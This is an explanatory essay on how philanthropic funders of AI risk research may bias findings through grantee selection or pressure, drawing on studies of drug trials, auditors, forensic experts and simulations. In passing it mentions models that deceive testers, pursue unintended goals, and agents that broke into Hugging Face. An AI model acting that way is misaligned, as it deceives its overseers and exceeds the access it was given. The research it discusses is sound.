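# How philanthropic funders can tilt AI risk research: choosing grantees versus putting pressure on them

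## Who pays for AI risk research, and what it means for money to tilt it

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale and what might prevent it. The worst outcomes researchers consider are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work. Much of the rest depends on cause funders, which are donors or foundations that pay for research to advance a cause, not to earn a profit. Most of them took the danger seriously before they began funding research. Such a funder can shape what a field concludes without telling researchers what to find.

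### What the research covers, and why so much of it is judgement

The field has three main parts. The first is technical safety, which concerns the behaviour of AI systems themselves. A 2026 call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, gives a fair summary of this work. The foundation wants research on why safety-trained models still act on unintended goals under pressure or in unfamiliar situations. It also wants tests that predict how a model will really behave, and ways to control what a system learns as well as what it says. Other topics include how to oversee systems whose work people can no longer check directly, and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

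Forecasters estimate when AI able to transform or dominate the world will exist (timelines) and the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe (risk estimates). Policy researchers study what governments and companies should do about the risk, such as setting testing rules, assigning liability or limiting development.

Any competent laboratory could check the answers to some of these questions, such as how often a given model deceives a tester in a given set-up. Whether that rate means a far stronger successor would escape control is a matter of judgement, because the successor does not exist yet and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. A researcher's answer therefore depends heavily on their prior, which is what they believed about the question before seeing the new evidence.

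Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an experiment's result is twice as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't, a researcher who began at 2% ends just under 4%, and a colleague who began at 20% ends at 33%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same experiment, but the gap between them has grown from 18 to about 29 percentage points.

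Funders work under the same uncertainty. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, says that for goals such as lowering the probability of a global catastrophe, its staff find formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and rely more on qualitative comparison. Funders' judgements can also change. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow, and that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. Continued fast progress now seems to him the default, though he adds in a footnote that extrapolating from recent trends in this way also drives bubbles.

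### The funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015. AI is one of more than a dozen causes it supports. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortune through Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its staff worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history, and the new name was meant to signal that other donors were welcome. Its internal programmes became funds that outside donors can join. It is still closely tied to Good Ventures. Tuna chairs the boards of both entities that employ most of its staff, and Moskovitz sits on both boards, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

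Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors on where to give and also runs its own funds. One of them, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, for work ranging from research to advocacy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which spends mostly on academic research.

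The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, only awkwardly fits the definition of a cause funder. Its purpose is charitable, but its wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, whose products its grantees may have to examine. That stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's work on AI risk.

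### How a grant is made

Most foundations rely on programme officers, staff who each know one field well and recommend grants in it. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual sequence. A staff member, the grant investigator, typically finds a person or organisation and arranges a conversation; open calls for applications are the exception. If interested, the investigator sends a short write-up to senior colleagues. The investigation that follows usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Once senior staff have approved the recommendation, it goes to the body that holds the money, such as Good Ventures, for legal checks and formal approval.

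That last step rarely changes anything. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's staff have conditionally approved went on to receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The staff, and often one person, therefore effectively make the decision. According to Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Open Philanthropy had a rule by 2017 that senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The remaining 10% could go ahead on the officer's judgement, subject to basic checks. Toner argued for this approach on the grounds that a few well-informed people can back good work that has no easily demonstrable evidence behind it. The rule also gives those people's priors a great deal of influence.

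Other funders divide the judgement differently. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, at least two team members must regard an opportunity as exceptional, and the donor receives a written report that includes the best case against the grant. Tallinn uses a more elaborate method, described in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Outside evaluators, called recommenders, each state how much good further money would do for every applicant as the grant grows. Tallinn states in the same form how much weight to give each recommender, software works through many possible ways of delegating the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

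The fund publishes its results by panel, which shows how much the choice of evaluator matters. In 2025 the six people on the main panel recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, while the three on a panel concerned with AI and freedom recommended about $1.56 million. That gap somewhat overstates the disagreement, since the panels had different themes and an evaluator has less reason to support an applicant whom others have already covered. Still, the institute might have received far less if only the main panel had evaluated it.

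Funders handle renewals differently. Coefficient's investigators commonly check in with a grantee every six months, and as the grant nears its end they open a new investigation that focuses on progress since the last one. Longview's staff ask at each check-in whether they would make the grant again. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a former grantee must apply again, probably to different recommenders, since these change from round to round.

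### Tilt, and four routes to it

Tilt is a systematic difference between what a funded field concludes and what it would conclude if funding did not depend on the funder's views. It can make the field's conclusions more or less alarming. Nobody can observe what the field would have concluded otherwise, so evidence of tilt is nearly always indirect.

Tilt is also different from error, because a funder who happens to be right about AI may pull a field towards the truth. But outsiders cannot tell whether the funder is right. Legislators and journalists treat agreement among researchers as evidence, and that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if the funding helped to produce it.

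**Grantee selection** tilts research when a funder picks people who already hold certain views or use certain methods. Toner gives an example from Open Philanthropy's early years. One kind of grant that staff found especially compelling went to people who seemed "especially competent and/or aligned with our values". If the person was strong enough, staff did not want to worry much about whether the particular idea looked strong. This is a sensible way to back talent, but people who share a funder's values often share its beliefs about AI too, and a grantmaker looking for good judgement will find it most easily in people who have reached the grantmaker's own conclusions.

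Pressure occurs when a grant, or the hope of one, changes what the same person studies, concludes or says. **Anticipation** is the form of pressure in which researchers adjust, without being asked, to what they expect the funder to reward. In an invented example, a forecasting group's new model pushes its timelines back by twenty years, four months before its renewal review. The programme officer has said nothing, but the group's director has read in Berger's letter that Coefficient's leadership is paying more attention to the possibility of short timelines. The director decides that the model needs another round of checks before publication, which a result in the other direction would not have received. Coefficient may well welcome such a finding, and Berger warns in the same letter against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors, but anticipation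 depends on what the director expects.

**Question selection** means funding some research questions and not others, whatever the answers are. The first criterion listed in the Schmidt Sciences call is "Research Agenda Fit", and the agenda's first aim is to explain why current safety methods still leave models with goals that fail under pressure. Applicants are free to report whatever they find, and the foundation wants them to say what they would learn if the project failed. But a call for research on why a problem persists will attract fewer studies of how much the problem matters in ordinary use.

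**Dependence** means having no comparable source of income or employment if one funder withdraws. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Even a grantee with a large grant is dependent only if no one else would replace the money. Toner lists whether an applicant could get the money elsewhere as an important question, and Longview's staff ask what would happen without their grant. Donors ask these questions to avoid wasting money on work that others would have funded. As a side effect, they favour grantees with no other source of funding,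 although Open Philanthropy also sometimes paid only part of a budget in the hope that other donors would join.

### Which conclusions money could tilt

Risk estimates and timelines are the most exposed to a funder's influence, since people produce them largely by judgement. A funder's views can also affect which risks researchers treat as important. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba names four starting areas for the OpenAI Foundation: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation chose them for their large near-term risks and immediate impact. A funder whose main worry was a takeover by AI systems a decade from now would probably have chosen different areas.

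Remedies differ at least as much. Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safe as societies built fire departments, wiring codes and testing bodies. He favours building similar protections while AI advances. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and committees with the power to veto. Researchers who spend years on one of these programmes will learn its merits in detail, but may know mainly the weaknesses of the other. In policy, grantmakers openly apply their own opinions. Longview Philanthropy's job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker* includes among the duties working out what good American AI policy looks like and then funding it.

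The fifth kind of conclusion is how researchers judge AI companies. A donor who fears AI may reward harsh verdicts on these companies, while a donor whose wealth comes from them has a reason to prefer mild ones. Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, and Stan infers that independent scrutiny of the leading companies will come to depend on their valuations. The figure doesn't establish this, because it is a projection for all American giving, most of which may have nothing to do with AI safety. But the OpenAI Foundation already holds its stake, and Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences are jointly sponsoring a call for research on the risks of interacting AI agents, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

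### Why the routes need separating

Suppose that funded researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% on average, and similar researchers without such funding put it at 5%. If grantee selection explains the gap, the funded researchers may all be saying what they believe and would say without the grant. If anticipation explains it, some of them are shading their conclusions, perhaps without noticing. Question selection could also produce the gap, even if every paper is accurate, because whole subjects are missing from the literature. Dependence describes how much a researcher stands to lose, and is not by itself an accusation, because some people with a great deal to lose still say what they think.

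A critic who alleges corruption on evidence of selection is therefore accusing honest people. Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A researcher who truthfully replies that no funder ever asked for a particular result has answered a charge of direct interference, but hasn't ruled out the other ways money can tilt research.

Remedies can also fail by addressing the pressure on grantees but not how they are chosen, or the reverse. A ten-year grant would free its holder from worry about renewal, but if the funder chose only people who shared its outlook, the grant would keep that choice in place for a decade. Mixed panels of evaluators could widen the range of grantees without helping a director who is nervous about the next review. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now offers some grantees matching pledges, which pay out when other donors give too, partly to make these organisations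 more independent. That should reduce dependence, but if the other donors share Tallinn's views about AI, the questions that get funded will stay much the same.

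## Telling selection from pressure

### What each claim says

Selection and pressure are both claims about what a researcher would have said without the grant. If a grantee puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%, selection implies that they would have said 30% anyway, while pressure implies that they would have given a different answer, perhaps 20%, or worked on another subject.

Economists have a standard way of setting this out. Let Y₁ be the figure a researcher would state with a grant, and Y₀ the figure the same researcher would state without one. F stands for the researchers who received grants, U for those who did not, and E for an average. An outsider can observe E[Y₁ | F], the average among the funded, and E[Y₀ | U], the average among the unfunded. Nobody can observe E[Y₀ | F], which is what the grantees would have said without their grants. Adding and subtracting that missing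 term splits the gap in two:

E[Y₁ | F] − E[Y₀ | U] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | F] + (E[Y₀ | F] − E[Y₀ | U])

In words, the gap between funded and unfunded researchers equals the effect of funding on the funded plus the difference that existed already.

Neither the existing difference nor the effect of funding corresponds exactly to the funder's conduct. The existing difference includes researchers' own choices, since some never apply to a funder whose outlook they dislike. The effect of funding includes honest learning, since a grant pays for a year of reading and experiments that may change a researcher's mind for good reasons. The effect counts as pressure only to the extent that it would not have occurred if the same money had come from a funder with no view on the question.

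Research on ordinary science grants has the same problem. Funded scientists usually publish more than others, but *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) points out that many studies do not establish whether the money made the scientists productive or the funder chose people who were already productive.

### An invented example

In this invented example, ten researchers privately put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent. A funder backs the five with the highest figures, taking one of the two at 10. The funded researchers average 36% and the unfunded ones 4.6%, a gap of 31.4 points, although nobody has changed their estimate. If funding also adds 4 points to the figure each grantee states, the gap becomes 35.4 points, of which 31.4 come from selection and 4 from pressure.

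The table also includes two variations. In one, grantees lower their figures. In the other, all ten researchers raise theirs slightly, and the unfunded ones do so because they hope to get the next grant.

| Invented case | Funded average | Unfunded average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shades | 36 | 4.6 | 31.4 |
| Each grantee adds 4 points | 40 | 4.6 | 35.4 |
| Each grantee subtracts 4 points | 32 | 4.6 | 27.4 |
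| All ten add 4 points | 40 | 8.6 | 31.4 |

Most of the 35.4-point gap exists because the grantees were worried to begin with, so blaming all of it on pressure would overstate the effect of pressure almost ninefold. But their earlier worry doesn't show that the grants changed nothing. In the third case, pressure makes the gap smaller, as might happen if grantees thought their funder wanted to look moderate to legislators.

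The last case is the most awkward, because the gap is the same as when nobody shades, yet every published figure is 4 points too high. The formula compares people who have a grant with people who don't, and here the hope of a grant raises both groups' figures equally. Detecting this would take a third group of people who neither have nor want the funder's money, and such people probably differ from the rest in other ways.

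### Comparisons that can separate the two

The most natural comparison is between the same person's views before and after a grant. This controls for temperament, training and long-held beliefs, which are the same on both dates. But outside events, such as a sharp improvement in AI systems, may also raise the researcher's estimate during the grant, so a study needs unfunded researchers to show how much opinion was changing anyway. Timing causes two further problems. A funder may notice a researcher because that person has begun to worry more, so a change that started before the grant could be mistaken for its effect. A researcher may also adjust their estimate in anticipation of applying. Someone who moves from 10% to 14% a year before applying, and stays there, shows no change when the grant comes. Recording every applicant's risk estimate would not solve this, because applicants already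 want the money when they give the figure.

**Sudden gains or losses of funding** avoid some of this problem if their cause has nothing to do with the researchers, as when a donor goes bankrupt or a foundation receives an unexpected bequest. But many losses do have to do with the recipient. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes how Peabody Coal, until then a frequent donor, stopped giving to the St Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, after the branch spoke against fossil fuel interests to the federal environmental regulator. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". A comparison of the branch's statements with its income would show that it was more critical when it had less of Peabody's money, but the criticism came before the loss. Even an accidental loss changes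 who is left to study, because some researchers leave the field and publish nothing more on the subject. Those who stay may turn to another donor with much the same views.

**Near-miss applicants** are those who fell just short of a grant. If a panel scores 200 proposals and funds the top 50, the applicants ranked 45th to 50th should closely resemble those ranked 51st to 56th, so later differences between the two groups can reasonably be attributed to the money. Wider groups make much worse comparisons. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) notes that many academics never apply for grants because of teaching or family duties, and that rejected applicants may differ from winners in ability.

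But a near-miss study needs a ranked list with a cut-off, and Coefficient Giving's usual procedure doesn't produce one, because its investigators mostly seek out grantees themselves. Where a list exists, the runners-up often apply again, so they may shade their statements in hope of a grant as much as the winners do out of gratitude. The study would also need roughly 570 winners and 570 near-misses to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level, if their opinions varied as much as the private estimates of the five invented grantees, which have a standard deviation of about 24 points. A study that followed the same people over time would need far fewer, about 63 funded and 63 unfunded researchers, if each person's answer drifted for reasons other than funding with a standard deviation of 8 points.

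Comparing **private with public statements** tests whether people say one thing in an anonymous survey and another under their own name. It would detect the 4 points in the invented example, but it would detect nothing if the grant had changed what people believe, because the private figure would have moved along with the public one. In a small field, respondents may also doubt that a survey is anonymous, and a researcher may soften a public figure because of colleagues or journalists rather than a funder.

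A funder could also change the terms of its grants and see how researchers respond. If longer grants made them bolder, that would be evidence that worry about renewal had been holding them back. But *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a study of American academics' preferences, warns that new terms will also change which researchers end up with the money. It estimates that the average researcher would give up about $50,000 of a grant to have it last a year longer. To tell the two effects apart, a funder would have to choose the grantees first and then randomly decide who gets the longer grants.

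### Gifts, drug trials and pollution audits

When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite comments from the public. Bertrand and colleagues matched the comments that companies and nonprofits submitted between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of gifts from the companies' foundations. They asked whether a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before.

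In the raw data, which cover about 122 million combinations of company, nonprofit and year, a recent gift is associated with a rise of 1.17 percentage points in the chance that both comment on the same rule, compared with an average chance of only 0.175%. Most of this link is selection. A drug company, for example, gives to health charities, and both have opinions on health rules. When Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair only with itself in other years, the figure fell by nearly nine-tenths to 0.13 points, which is still a 76% increase over the average chance.

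The split does not exactly match the one in the formula. A nonprofit that received money every year and adjusted its comments every year would never appear to change, so the method would count its behaviour as a lasting trait of the pair. Some of the nine-tenths may therefore be pressure. Some of the remaining tenth may also be a subtler kind of selection, since a company might give to a nonprofit in a year when the two happen to agree, and the gift would then pay for a comment the nonprofit sincerely wanted to make. Bertrand and colleagues call this reading "comments facilitation" and the harsher one "comments-for-sale". They do not settle which is right, but they point out that facilitation would require companies to aim their gifts very precisely. In their strictest test, gifts made in the year after a comment had no link with commenting, which counts against the idea that the two organisations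 simply shared an interest for several years.

The evidence on what the nonprofits said is weaker than the evidence on whether they spoke. After a gift, a pair's comments were closer in wording by 6.1% of a standard deviation, which is significant only by the loosest conventional standard. Individual cases can look more damning, but they can't show what a nonprofit would have said without the gift. For example, an association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, then described the evidence as "unclear" after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million with no strings attached. Research and policy groups, the nonprofits most like AI safety grantees, seemed less responsive to gifts than other nonprofits, but that difference was marginally significant at best.

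Drug trials allow a different comparison, because different sponsors often test the same question. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that compared the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked better by 0.17 standard deviations when its own manufacturer was involved, which is about half the average advantage of a drug over the weakest treatment in its trial (0.35).

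Comparing similar trials mattered here too. Companies tended to fund trials of more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competing drugs. In a simple comparison of industry trials with independent ones, both habits would have looked like bias in the results.

Oostrom found that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair were alike in dose, length, number of patients and most other recorded features. Differences in design explained almost none of the effect, though this estimate is imprecise. Publication explained much more. Trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and by rough calculations, missing trials account for between 50% and 90% of the effect. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, although other rules and habits were changing in the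 same years.

Her design holds the drugs constant but not the researchers, so a company that hired investigators whose methods happened to suit its product would add to the measured effect without putting pressure on anyone. Selection and pressure both occurred in the history of anti-arrhythmic drugs, which treat irregular heartbeats. According to *What, Me Worry?* (2021), the industry sought out and funded scholars whose methods would make its products look best, and it blacklisted researchers who raised concerns. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner built a model of this selective funding in which nobody has to be dishonest.

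The study that comes closest to holding the person constant is about pollution auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and the plants normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate agency repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

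Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Under the new one, such false reports were 80% less likely. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and the improvement held up when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under one with the same auditor's work under the other, so selection of more honest auditors cannot explain it. But all the changes were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors and how much came from checking their work.

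### A funder with no product to sell

A drug company wants its drug to win, and a factory wants a reading below the limit, but it is harder to tell what a cause funder wants. Oostrom considered only commercial incentives partly for this reason. Universities and governments may also like striking results, but that preference does not favour one drug over the other. A foundation that spends heavily on AI risk might welcome evidence that the danger is great, which justifies the programme, or evidence that its remedies work, which makes the danger look smaller. If two grantees guess the first and add 10 points to their estimates while two others guess the second and subtract 10, the average effect is zero even though all four have misreported their views. Anyone testing for pressure therefore needs to ask grantees what they think the funder hopes to hear, and to do so before looking at their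 conclusions.

Expert witnesses are a better guide than drug companies because they sell no product but still work for one side. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe that the defence had hired them and others that the prosecution had. The experts had agreed to take part in exchange for a two-day workshop on tests for sexually violent offenders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. They scored each offender on two standard measures of risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the two groups differed by as much as 0.85 standard deviations on some comparisons. Because both groups had the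 same files and scoring instructions, prior differences between cases are an unlikely explanation.

Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, studied selection in the same profession. She measured how strongly 206 forensic psychologists supported the death penalty and asked whose requests they would accept in capital cases. Most, 140 of them, would work for the defence, the prosecution or the court. Eighteen would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Their support for the death penalty averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale, against 3.3 among those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Another 42 refused all capital cases, and they were also less supportive than the 140. The experts had begun sorting themselves by their views before any lawyer chose among them,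 and researchers may well do the same when they decide where to apply for money.

Together, the two studies show that both terms of the formula can be large in one profession at once. They may also increase each other. Neal suggests that an expert who already leans one way may be swayed further by the lawyer's theory of the case. The likely mechanisms do not require a commercial motive. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* lists a sense of belonging to a team and a kind of tunnel vision in which experts give more weight to evidence that favors the side that hired them. A researcher who attends a foundation's retreats and shares its purpose could be affected by both.

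A prosecutor's preferred answer is obvious, whereas a foundation may say sincerely that it wants its grantees to prove it wrong, which should make the effect weaker in AI safety than in the courtroom. But a psychologist who disappoints one lawyer can work for another next month, while a researcher may know of only one foundation that pays for the work, and that should strengthen the effect. None of the effect sizes can serve as an estimate for AI research. The pollution study also relied on a second measurement that showed which reports were false, and AI risk research mostly lacks one. A rival team with different funding could repeat research that produces countable results, such as tests of how often a model deceives its overseers, and that would make Oostrom's comparison possible, but it would not help check an estimate such as a 30% chance of catastrophe.

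The forensic experiment is easier to copy for judgements of that sort. An investigator could give researchers the same file of evidence about an AI system, tell each one at random that a safety foundation, an AI company or a statistics office had commissioned the review, and ask for a risk estimate. Random assignment would spread worried and unworried researchers evenly across the groups, apart from chance, so any larger difference between the groups' estimates would come from the name of the client. The test would probably understate pressure, since no researcher's future salary would depend on the answer. The investigator would also have to either deceive people in a field where many know one another or persuade three real clients to commission the same review.

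## How choosing researchers can bias a field of honest people

An experiment that varies the client's name can catch researchers whose answers depend on the client. But a funder can also push a field towards a false conclusion when no researcher's answers depend on the client. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains how, using an episode from medicine and a computer model.

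### The heart drugs

In the late 1970s Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, proposed that doctors might prevent sudden deaths from heart disease by suppressing certain irregular heartbeats. He warned that the available drugs could make an irregular rhythm worse, and that the vast majority of people with these heartbeats needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether it kept them alive.

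Two other cardiologists, Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, were more hopeful about the drugs and measured whether a drug reduced the number of irregular heartbeats. A heart monitor can show that within days or weeks, whereas a study of deaths takes years and costs far more. Medical researchers call a measure used in place of the outcome that matters a surrogate endpoint. Nobody yet knew whether reducing irregular beats would prevent deaths.

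The drug companies went to Morganroth and Winkle. *The Fundamental Antagonism* (Holman, 2015), an earlier and fuller account of the case, reports that Lown's restrictions would have excluded nearly 85% of the patients to whom manufacturers hoped to sell. When the manufacturers convened a conference on how the FDA, the American drug regulator, should evaluate these drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Speakers argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive" and that Lown's way of grading patients was unsuitable for research. Researchers with other views attended but did not present. During the early 1980s, the count of irregular beats became the field's default measure, even among researchers who took no industry money.

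Winkle then changed his mind. One of his patients, who was taking a drug called Enkaid, developed a rapid heartbeat that standard treatment could not stop. Winkle reviewed 140 other cases and found ten more serious incidents, some of them fatal. Three journals rejected his paper before a fourth, whose editor he knew, published it. Companies cancelled their contracts with him, and 3M, which made a similar drug called Tambocor, broke off talks about future trials. Morganroth's funding continued, and he published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. As far as Holman and Bruner could tell from his papers, he recommended the same methods in 1986 as in 1978.

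The US National Institutes of Health eventually organised a trial that counted deaths, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). It enrolled heart attack survivors after one of the drugs had suppressed their irregular beats, which meant that treatment had worked by the field's usual measure. It then randomly assigned each patient to that drug or a placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reported that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to Enkaid or Tambocor had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The investigators had already stopped this part of the trial, and *Preliminary report* (1989) advised doctors not to give either drug to such patients.

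An earlier, much smaller trial had shown signs of the same danger. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients died on a related drug, lorcainide, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Yet the investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective, because it had reduced severe irregular rhythms among the patients who were still being measured. Holman lists this trial among early results that were not published at the time.

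The number of people the drugs killed outside the trials is less certain. Holman and Bruner repeat an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands, from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) compared drug sales with American death rates from coronary disease and could not confirm that estimate. Death rates fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991, while sales of the new drugs rose and then collapsed. This comparison would have missed a steady number of deaths from older drugs of the same family, but it should have detected 6,000 or more extra deaths a year from the new ones.

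Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies only had to find researchers whose honest methods suited them and pay for more of that work, without corrupting anyone. The history supports this only in part. Morganroth's consistency counts against the crudest kind of pressure, in which a researcher takes the money and then changes sides. It can't rule out that funding kept a researcher from abandoning a view as evidence against it accumulated. Colleagues who saw what happened to Winkle also had a reason to keep similar findings to themselves, which would be anticipation. Holman admits that it is often hard to tell whether the experts on FDA panels held convenient views because they worked for industry, or the reverse. Marketing also played a part, with 3M publishing the same dosing trial six times. So the case can't show how much effect selection would have had by itself, and Holman and Bruner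 built their model to find out.

### How the model works

Holman and Bruner adapted a simulation by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. A community of 20 researchers must decide between withholding the drug and giving it. Withholding it succeeds 50% of the time and giving it 45%, so patients are better off without it. The researchers don't know this, but they all want to find out.

Each round has three steps:

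1. Each researcher tries whichever action they currently believe is better. The most productive run 100 trials a round and the least productive 50.
2. Researchers share their results with their contacts, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their contacts.
3. There is a 2% chance that one researcher, picked at random, leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs and random productivity, and copies the methods of someone already there. The chance of copying a particular person is proportional to the number of trials that person runs, on the assumption that prominent researchers train more students.

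The researchers' methods differ, as Lown's and Morganroth's did. Someone who defines success as a steadier heartbeat will record more successes for the drug than someone who counts survivors. The simulation represents this by giving each researcher a personal success rate for each action, drawn from a normal distribution around the true rate. The distribution's standard deviation, σ, measures how diverse the community's methods are. A researcher whose personal rates are 52% for the drug and 49% for no drug will honestly find that the drug works better, however many trials she runs, and her colleagues will take her results at face value.

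A company then begins paying for F extra trials per round by each researcher whose own success rate with the drug exceeds the true rate of 45% by more than a threshold, T. If T is 3 percentage points, a researcher needs a success rate above 48% to qualify. The money doesn't change anyone's methods or how they weigh evidence, so Holman and Bruner's model excludes pressure by design.

### What happens when the money arrives

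Even without a company, the community in this model becomes less likely to settle on the better action as its methods become more diverse (higher σ). At moderate values of σ, many runs end with everybody giving the drug, because methods that make the drug look good are common enough to mislead colleagues and to spread to newcomers by luck.

Company money makes this worse. Holman and Bruner compared no funding with funding for 20 and for 100 extra trials per round, and the community reached the truth less often as funding increased. Even small values of F and T did considerable damage. The pattern held whether researchers had many contacts or few.

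If everyone uses the same methods, however, the company has no effect, because it can't pick researchers whose methods differ from the rest. The table below, calculated from the model's starting values with T at 3 points, shows how quickly the company's options grow.

| Diversity of methods (σ) | Researchers who qualify for company money | Researchers whose methods rank the drug first |
|---|---|---|
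| 0 | none | none |
| 1 point | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 3 points | 16% | 12% |
| 6 points | 31% | 28% |

In the third row, about three researchers in a community of 20 qualify. The company doesn't require their methods to rank the drug first, but 44% of those who qualify use methods that rank it first, compared with 12% of all researchers.

The extra trials give the company's favourites a larger share of the evidence that colleagues see. They also bring those researchers more students, who will then qualify for company money themselves. Suppose three of the 20 researchers have qualifying methods and everyone runs 75 trials a round before funding. Without the company, these methods have a 15% chance of eventually spreading to the whole community by luck. With 20 extra trials per round for each person who uses them, the chance rises to about 49%, and with 100 extra trials it is about 91%. With 100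 extra trials each, three supported researchers run 29% of all trials, and six would run half.

### A second funder can make it worse

To test a possible remedy, Holman and Bruner added a funder with no stake in the answer to their model, calling it the NSF after the American science agency. They tried two policies. Under the first, the NSF rewarded merit by giving money to anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, which made the community less accurate.

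This happens because productivity before any funding is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of all researchers pass the bar unaided. With 20 extra trials from the company, 90% of its favourites pass. The independent funder has no preference for the drug, but it mistakes the extra trials for merit and gives those researchers more money. Something similar may have happened with the heart drugs, since many industry-supported researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

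Under the second policy, the independent funder ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity. Researchers the company favoured then had no initial advantage, and the community became significantly more accurate. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that a real agency would struggle to do this because researchers' funding disclosures are seriously flawed.

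### A company that has to learn whom to back

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object mainly to Holman and Bruner's assumption that the company knows every researcher's personal success rate from the start, which no real company could. They therefore built a model in which the company has to learn these rates.

In their version, 100 scientists test a hypothesis that is true but bad for business. Each has a fixed chance of confirming it, drawn from a normal distribution centered on 55%. The company starts with no information about them. After each of 400 rounds, it raises its rating of the scientists it funded who reached a convenient result and lowers its rating of those who did not, a technique called reinforcement learning. Half the time, it chooses whom to fund at random. Otherwise it would commit too early to scientists who had produced a few convenient results by chance, and it would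 fail to shift the field.

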